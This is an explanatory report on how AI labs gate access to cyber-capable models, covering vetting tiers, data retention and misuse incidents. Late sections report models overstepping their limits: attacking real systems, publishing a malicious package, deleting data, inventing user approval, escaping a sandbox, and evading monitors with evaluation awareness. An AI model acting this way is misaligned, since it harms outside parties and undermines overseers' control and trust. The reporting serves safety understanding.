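OpenAI uses the phrase "reduced refusals" for every relaxed setting, but GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red refuses far less than Sol does under Blue. A team that needs a particular kind of help should test such requests on each model before deciding which approval to seek.

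Ordinary Daybreak approval covers a security company's internal work but not its products. Internal work can include a consultant testing a client's network with the client's explicit permission.

OpenAI set up the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for products in June. Neowin reported that the programme would let security vendors and service providers use GPT-5.5 with relaxed classifiers. According to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners got the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber at first.

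The general model is enough for many security products. OpenAI suggested GPT-5.5 for reviewing changes to the outside code a program depends on, connecting signals from different monitoring tools, and drafting rules to detect attacks. It suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber when a partner needs an exploit to prove to the software's developer that a flaw is real. When OpenAI launched the variant in May, it published statements from Cisco, SentinelOne and Snyk, and all three companies discussed GPT-5.5.

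Which model a company gets also depends on how it gets access. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol and Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, both a generation behind OpenAI's current models.

### Which design serves defenders better

Release dates are the firmest evidence for comparing the two designs. Since June, Anthropic has launched each Mythos model together with its public counterpart, because both have the same weights. OpenAI has released its variants two to nine weeks after their base models. The dates below for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The count of weeks for GPT-5.6 excludes its earlier limited preview.

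| General model | Specialised variant | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, 7 May | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | GPT-5.6-Cyber, 10 August | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | 63 |

The variant quickest to arrive was the one OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less. The stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber took until June, about two months after GPT-5.5. A lab could avoid the delay by finishing the variant before releasing the general model, but it would then have to either hold back the general model or start the extra training on an unfinished one.

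A variant can also fall behind soon after it comes out. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It released Astra, a general model rated "Critical", the top level, 24 days later. For the next two months, a researcher in Daybreak Red could use either a variant that seldom refused or a much more capable general model. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra had in turn replaced the model that GPT-6 Cyber was based on.

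There is less evidence about breadth of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber writes short reports, which suggests that training for one kind of work can weaken another, even within security. A security team also has to read unfamiliar code, write ordinary software and explain its findings to managers, so a general model should suit it better overall. In both May and August, OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with the general model, which is consistent with this. A team with access to both could use the variant for an exploit and the general model for the report.

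Testing probably costs more with variants, although neither lab has given a figure. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developer did not intend, so each variant needs its own safety tests. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately against its "Critical" threshold and released it before publishing its system card. GPT-6 Cyber needed its own system card and another round of outside tests. Anthropic can test the abilities of Fable and Mythos once, but then has to check that each version's safeguards work.

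Specialised variants also create expense and work for customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so it uses more tokens. OpenAI will remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after launch, and customers who built tools on it will have to move to another model by then. General models get replaced as well, but a company that uses both has to keep up with two sets of changes.

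A lab can control access by account with either design. Daybreak approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular employees or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then switch it on. Choosing Red does not switch the user to a Cyber model, so an organisation can keep most of its work on the general model.

A lab can also use filters to vary the safeguards by account. If Anthropic decided that one Mythos customer no longer needed to write exploits, it could restore the relevant classifier for that customer alone. Astra's adjustable threshold for refusals gives OpenAI some of the same flexibility with a general model. If the threshold works well enough, OpenAI may have less need for separate variants.

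The harm from a leaked account depends heavily on what the model still refuses to do. Someone who stole access to GPT-5.6-Cyber in August would have had a model that completed 95.0% of the requests for advanced attack techniques, compared with 2.0% for Sol used through a stolen Blue account. This is strong evidence that a stolen variant can be much more dangerous than a stolen general model without its outer filters. The 2.0% figure doesn't apply to Mythos, though, because Mythos writes exploits for approved teams, so it must refuse much less than Sol did.

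Because of this danger, OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). By default, API requests must also come from a network that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key alone would not be enough to gain access.

A separate variant avoids the main drawback of Anthropic's design, which is that the public model has all the restricted model's abilities. Someone who got past Sol's outer filters still had to overcome its trained refusals, and lacked whatever extra skill OpenAI had given GPT-5.6-Cyber. That difference in skill has since shrunk. Irregular found Astra, OpenAI's public flagship, broadly comparable to GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI now depends on safeguards around a very capable public model, much as Anthropic does.

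### Google and Moonshot

Google's arrangement resembles Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched its flagship Gemini 4 Argon in September, according to Riley. Early access is a different benefit from lighter safeguards, and a defender who needs a working exploit may gain little from starting early if the model refuses to write one.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI left attack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less dangerous, so every user, whether a hospital's security team or a criminal, gets the same weakened model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. This supports the view that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning.

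Moonshot had few other options, because it planned to publish the weights, after which it could not vet users or filter their requests. Leaving attack material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in a downloaded copy, but anyone with enough computing power and suitable attack data can undo it by fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro into their own Cyber variant.

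## Who is admitted and on what terms

Unlike Moonshot, Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so it can decide who uses Mythos. For the first six months, it chose the organisations itself. Since 6 October 2026, any security team or individual researcher can apply.

### Selection by invitation

Ten of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners supply technology that other organisations build on. Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems, NVIDIA and Broadcom design chips, Cisco makes network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. Amazon Web Services rents out computing power, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects. The eleventh partner, JPMorganChase, is a bank. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations, which it did not name in its announcement. They could scan open-source programs as well as their own.

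On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, which the first group had barely covered. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

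Choosing partners this way favours companies whose software is widely used. A single hospital reaches far fewer than 100 million people, but the supplier of its patient-records system might reach that many. With only about 200 places to fill, favouring suppliers is reasonable because one fix by a supplier protects every hospital that installs it. Suppliers' fixes don't help with programs that a hospital wrote itself or set up badly.

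New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get the model. This was reasonable, since a thief would look for the partner with the weakest defences. But under the differential access proposal of 2025, power and water operators would be among the first to get access, and many of them lack the staff to meet strict requirements. In October, Anthropic (2026) began to address this with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It offers models, threat research and on-site engineers to the people who protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

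Inviting partners also favours organisations that can get a lab's attention. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but had admitted about 200.

### Selection by application

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already took applications before October, but it offered only one level of access. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a private German technology blog, describes joining it. A classifier had stopped an answer from Opus 5.5 mid-session and switched the work to Opus 4.8. The blogger applied, went through an identity check and completed the process that day.

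In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic combined the programme with Glasswing and divided it into three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A lone researcher in the lowest tier uses the same Mythos model as a team that tests power grids in the highest tier, and only the safeguards differ. The table follows Anthropic's current rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
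|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
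| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Required evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, a statement that basic account security is in place | The same, with stricter security controls and proof of an established testing team | Further security controls, proof of authority to test such systems, a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
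| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for teams that do this to systems such as flight controls, power grids and transfers between banks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

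In every tier, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose.

The last of these catches only careless people, because a competent criminal will not state their purpose. The other five also apply to honest testers, so a company that wants to know whether its own website would survive a flood of traffic has to test that without Claude.

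Anthropic can check some of the evidence more easily than the rest. For Red Team Access, it prefers links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For account security, it mostly relies on the applicant's word, but enforces some requirements through its own software. In the Console, where API customers manage their accounts, a workspace gets no access until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

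From 15 December 2026, Defense Access, the lowest tier, will require phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a hardware key that does not work on a fake login page. It will also no longer allow long-lived API keys, which work like passwords for software and let anyone who copies them use the account. Anthropic also requires data retention from all members except exempt organisations.

### A bank's red team applies

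If a bank employs twelve people to test its systems by attacking them, they need Red Team Access to have Mythos write exploits. An administrator of the bank's Console or Claude Enterprise account submits one application for the whole organisation, giving the bank's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator may also have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie.

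The bank then has to show that it runs a serious security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current certificate under a recognised security standard, or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The bank also names its red team and the team's leader, gives the approximate headcount, and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. As evidence of the team's skill, it supplies members' certifications, published research or a redacted test report. If the bank applies as an operator of critical infrastructure, it must also provide its listing in the sector's official register.

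A partner must also attest that it has phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. A large bank probably has all of these already.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that first and continues to review the rest of the application, so the bank's security staff don't have to work under the public safeguards while they wait. In the meantime, they can use Mythos to analyse malware or confirm that a reported flaw is real, but not to run a penetration test. If Anthropic turns down the Red Team application, the bank keeps Defense Access and can apply again after seven days.

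After approval, the administrator still has to set up access in the Console by creating a workspace for the red team, adding the twelve testers, turning on Red Team Access and turning off API keys. Only people on the team named in the application may join. Each of the bank's Console administrators also counts towards the limit of 75, even if they do no testing. With twelve testers and five administrators, the bank uses 17 places. If it had 70 administrators, it would use 82, and every workspace would lose access until the number came down. A large company may therefore need to reduce its number of administrators first.

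Anthropic advises members to keep each tier in its own workspace or role. The bank could limit Defense Access to its incident responders and developers who do some security work, with no tier for everyone else. It could not do this on a Team plan, the smaller business subscription, because approval on that plan covers every user.

Red Team Access would let the testers attack the bank's own website and internal network. If they also had authority to test the infrastructure that moves money between banks, they might need Specialized Access. To apply, they would have to list the tasks they could not do in the lower tier, and Anthropic would review the application with the US government.

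### Work for clients

Many banks hire outside testers. A testing firm has to apply for itself, and joining a tier is only the first step, because by default members may not test on behalf of clients. They may work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, or look for flaws in other people's products on their own account, for example to claim a bug bounty.

The firm needs a second approval to test a client's systems, usually for a managed service in which the firm's staff run Claude, review the results and send the client a finished report or patched code. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Each service needs a separate application that names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

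OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval already covers authorised tests of a client's network, so small consultancies have less paperwork than under Anthropic's rule. That rule gives Anthropic a record of which firms pass results on to whom, which should help if one of those firms' clients turns out to be an attacker.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI planned from the start to admit thousands of people, so it had to rely more on standard checks. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model it offered in May 2026, OpenAI required stronger verification and agreed with each partner in advance how it would use the model.

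From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects accounts against phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their staff already signed in through a phishing-resistant system. Anthropic was due to extend a similar rule to its lowest tier six months later. OpenAI's wording shows that individuals could get its most permissive models, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access.

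OpenAI wrote that, to widen access, it needed more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. An identity check establishes only who is using the model. Anthropic's form for red teams covers permission with a general promise that someone will approve each test. The promise covers future tests, so the form can't establish whether the owner of a particular target agreed.

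### The programme for life scientists

Biologists apply separately, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic has opened more slowly. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a first group had joined, and Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon". By November, it was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted life-science organisations.

Scientists can easily confuse this access with two other offers, which provide more use of Claude but don't lift its safeguards. The first is a team plan for laboratories. Anthropic requires the applicant to be a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, who can then add other researchers. The second provides up to $50,000 in credits for a research project, and any researcher may apply. A virologist could get both and still have professional questions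 to Fable rerouted to a weaker model.

### Prices and credits

Anthropic promised its partners $100 million in credits, so few of the early ones would have paid the April price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens at first. Organisations outside the programme did not get access to the model or the credits. If the first 50 or so organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have received about $2 million, enough for a hundred searches like Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD.

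Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that improve open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. According to Anthropic, the grants are for fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating the work so that other projects can copy it, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack.

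Individuals who join the Cyber Verification Program pay for access themselves. On Claude's Pro plan, Mythos is available only through credits bought on top of the subscription. The larger Max and Ultra plans include some use of Mythos, but Mythos and Fable together can account for at most half of the weekly allowance.

### Whether labs now choose who can compete

Security companies used to compete on their people, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in June that they now also compete on access to models, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". If a company with Mythos can find flaws that its rivals can't, a lab that approves one company and refuses another influences which of them wins customers. The labs also earn money from the companies they admit.

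The labs also sell security products, which makes the conflict of interest worse. When Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, began to run on Mythos 5 on 21 August, companies outside Anthropic's partner group could only register their interest in building on the model. When the new programme opened in October, Anthropic still didn't accept applications to build products for customers on the model. It has since begun to accept them for defensive products that customers can't steer. A start-up outside the partner group therefore began at least six weeks behind Claude Security.

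Small firms can be admitted, but some will struggle to qualify for the top two tiers. A testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with any one of several proofs in its own name. The easiest is probably a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which even a new company could have. Without such a proof, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A freelance penetration tester with 20 years' experience, no credit in the company's name and no colleagues would fail on the number of testers alone.

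**Applicants outside the United States** have had less reliable access. The June expansion of Glasswing included organisations from more than 15 countries, but it gave access to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 followed a week later, and the US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend it. When the government lifted its restrictions, only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), reports that Mythos 5.1 was also open only to some vetted US organisations until October. A European water company that joined Glasswing in June could therefore have spent the summer with an older model than its American counterpart.

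The October rules do not limit applications to Americans, but Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or that an authority could compel the applicant to hand over access. These risks are real, but a company that can replace its API keys and check its staff still can't change its country's laws, so two equally careful firms in different countries may get different answers. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

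Early members also keep an advantage. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that existing Glasswing members, including those Anthropic invited in April, would move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions. They don't need new approval for the current models. A newcomer to that tier has to prove both its authority to test critical systems and its need for more than Red Team Access.

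The lowest tier is open to individuals, which partly answers this objection. A researcher working alone can now apply for Mythos, whose first version was available to about 50 organisations in April, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This removes much of the advantage that larger organisations had in defensive work. It doesn't help freelance penetration testers, because they live off offensive work and Anthropic reserves that use for organisations.

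Open-source maintainers get more direct help. Besides the grants, in October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its own scanner, Codex Security. A volunteer who uses a free scan doesn't have to pay for tokens or learn to run the model. The Defender Advantage Fund will reach fewer people at first, because Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants. None of this money is meant for a small commercial firm that competes with an early Glasswing partner.

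The published criteria are the best answer to the complaint about lobbying. A firm can now read the requirements and work to meet them, which it could not do when admission was by invitation. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A refused applicant can reapply, but Anthropic also decides the new application. The criteria also don't show how Anthropic weighs an applicant's country against the strength of its evidence. Figures for approvals and refusals by country and firm size would be a much better test of fairness than the criteria.

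A refusal matters less if the applicant can go elsewhere. A security firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, or run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines without anyone's approval. This limits the power of any one lab, although a European or Asian firm that American labs turn away may end up depending on a Chinese model. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", so a firm without approval faces those blocks on Opus 5.5 as well as losing access to the most capable model.

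In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. The company did not propose that this body decide who gets its models. If the body made that decision, a lab would no longer choose among firms that are both its customers and its competitors.

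## How use is monitored and how access has failed

Anthropic checks an organisation before admitting it, but the organisation may then use Mythos for months. In that time, an employee may turn dishonest or someone may steal an account. Because Anthropic lifts some of Fable's classifiers on Mythos, it depends more on noticing misuse and cutting off the account.

### Keeping prompts and answers for 30 days

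Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored customers' prompts to Fable and Mythos models, and the models' responses, for at least 30 days. The rule applies on every platform, including other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and not to train models on it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. An extortion campaign may consist of many small tasks that could each look like ordinary work. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it would miss both patterns.

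Automated systems search the stored data for signs of harm. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a conversation, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access if it is flagged. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

This protects against a single dangerous answer less well than a block would, because Anthropic cannot take back an exploit that Mythos has already written. It works better against long campaigns, although an attacker could spread the work over several months so that Anthropic deletes its records of the early steps before the later ones arrive.

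Sign-in rules limit how long a thief can use a stolen account. Members of the lowest tier, Defense Access, must use a second proof of identity and replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a copied key works for a week at most. The highest tier also requires single sign-on and company-managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic can withdraw access for violations it detects.

### Customers who had been promised that nothing would be stored

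Many banks, law firms and other businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. In June they had to choose between keeping the arrangement with older models and turning on retention to use Fable or, if approved, Mythos.

Some customers handle privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Strict rules govern who may read these, and a reviewer at Anthropic might not qualify. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised the possibility that governments might see data kept for safety monitoring. Customers also worried about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention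 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

That headline goes too far. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a different way to store the data, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and kept 30-day retention as the default. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three parts, each of which a customer can choose separately:

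- The customer stores the record of its use in its own cloud account.
- The customer holds the encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Wells Fargo, a bank that helped design the system, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

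Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer also wants to stop the thief. If the customer is the one misusing the model, a flag would warn the wrongdoer, and Anthropic would have to rely on its original vetting or another safeguard.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and customers were still waiting for it when Mythos 5.2 came out in November. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work, though Anthropic may withdraw this exemption, for instance after misuse. Eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

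The exemption is harder to justify for Mythos than for Fable. Exempt Fable customers still face the full set of classifiers, while exempt security teams on Mythos face fewer and leave no stored record for Anthropic to search. Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time, so it relies heavily on these customers' own security staff.

The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of flags, which Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic requires security companies to leave retention on if they build defensive products on Claude for their own customers.

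### The unauthorised access of April 2026

A small group in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

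A source told Bloomberg that the group's members had used the model regularly, but not for security work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through the systems of one of its suppliers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that supplier.

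Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the access from outside rather than from its own monitoring. If the group really avoided security work, automated systems looking for attacks would have had little to flag, and Anthropic would have needed to notice that the users were unauthorised.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which is a good reason to expect leaks from any programme of this size. He also concluded that China must have got in, but that is a guess, since a contractor's friends finding a way in is weak evidence that a foreign state did.

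The weak point in the April case was a supplier to Anthropic, not a Glasswing partner, so background checks and secure devices at partners would not have fixed it. Anthropic introduced data retention for Mythos two months later, but it cited attacks spread over many requests as the reason, so it is unclear whether the April case changed the company's rules.

Stolen accounts have remained a problem. In September, Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models over the previous few months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic did not say whether any of those credentials gave access to Mythos.

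In April, and in the thefts Anthropic described, people used access that belonged to somebody else. Both cases support secure sign-in and monitoring more than stricter vetting of applicants. An approved user who turned to crime would be harder to catch, because a red team writes exploits and looks for ways into networks every day, so its normal traffic resembles an attack.

### When the model attacks the wrong target

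An honest partner can also cause harm if the model goes beyond its instructions. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth. The same outside company had built all the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

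The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve hidden text from a practice machine, but instead it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied its users' data and deleted records.

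Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It reconsidered after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from several points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic calls the original model's behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

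Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. This is little reassurance for a vetted red team, whose job is to attack systems. The team's real assignments also look much like practice exercises. If a bank's network connects to a supplier's, the model has to identify which systems the bank's permission covers.

Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth:

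| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions | Would have blocked two |
| A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

Anthropic relaxes its most effective safeguard for approved security teams. The monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards failed because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. This is a reason to doubt that reading a model's reasoning afterwards can replace blocking, though it doesn't measure how well Anthropic's flags work on customers' traffic.

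In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how closely the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. It has given METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. It has also set security requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

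### Why Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk

A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. A more capable model can do more damage when it does this, even if it does so less often. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Mythos Preview's system card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin", but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk.

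In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" for Mythos 5. It raised the rating to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and kept it there for Mythos 5.1. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain. Its pre-release tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and had not revealed anything as serious as the incidents.

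The higher rating therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 behaves worse than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's automated audit, it scored better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, partly because it was more likely to accept unproven claims of permission. Anthropic does not check each target that a red team attacks, so the model's caution is one of the few remaining obstacles to a dishonest employee.

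Mythos 5.1 has also occasionally invented permission. In one case inside Anthropic, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a similar rate, an organisation running millions of completions could still see many cases.

Listing the permitted systems in the prompt should help a red team keep the model within limits. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit limits less often than Anthropic's earlier models did, and the prompts in the July incidents did not specify which systems the models could attack. The team should still block the model's access to all other systems, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

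Isolation can also fail. An outside tester ran the model in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable form) outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model did not hide what it was doing or change anything outside the test. The weakness could in theory have let the model run any code, but the tester has since fixed it.

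Mythos 5.1 may also be harder to monitor. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded 22% of the time with its written reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded about 15% of the time in both settings, against an older monitor. The test measures whether a model can do this when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence of a problem.

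Lifting safeguards may make a model safer against attackers who hide instructions in the code it reads. In a demanding test, such attacks succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but only after a classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A security team using Mythos would trigger that fallback less often. But the classifiers determined which requests went to which model, so the comparison does not prove that Mythos would have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8.

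### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5.2

The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it. In an article on the launch, Pogorelec also reported less sandbox-breaking behaviour, which would help teams that let the model work alone.

A change in how the model responds to tests makes such results harder to interpret. During its automated audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

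If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The Mythos 5 incident points to the opposite danger, that a model may be more reckless when it treats real systems as an exercise. A partner can't tell from the 43% figure which danger is more likely in its own network. Anthropic could help answer this by reducing the model's awareness of being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes.

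## How partners find and fix software flaws

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and roughly 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Repairs have lagged far behind, at least in open-source software, where outsiders can track them.

A company that scans its own code can hand a finding to a colleague, but someone who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to get its maintainers, often volunteers, to spend time on it. The steps are much the same in both cases, but work accumulates at different stages.

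### Choosing the code and searching it

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own repositories. A year earlier, it had simply pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asked for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) explains that this covered little because a coding agent follows one idea at a time. In a project of 100,000 lines, the agent's working memory fills up after it has usefully examined perhaps a tenth of one percent of what an attacker might reach.

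Cloudflare therefore built a harness, which is software that runs many copies of a model, gives each a task and collects the results. One agent first reads the whole repository and writes a guide covering how to build the program, where outside data enters and which parts trust each other. The harness then queues narrow tasks, each pairing one type of attack with one part of the code. About 50 agents work through the queue at once, each with a few helpers. Because the model tends to drift towards types of attack that have already worked, the agents also flag areas they only skimmed, and these go back into the queue.

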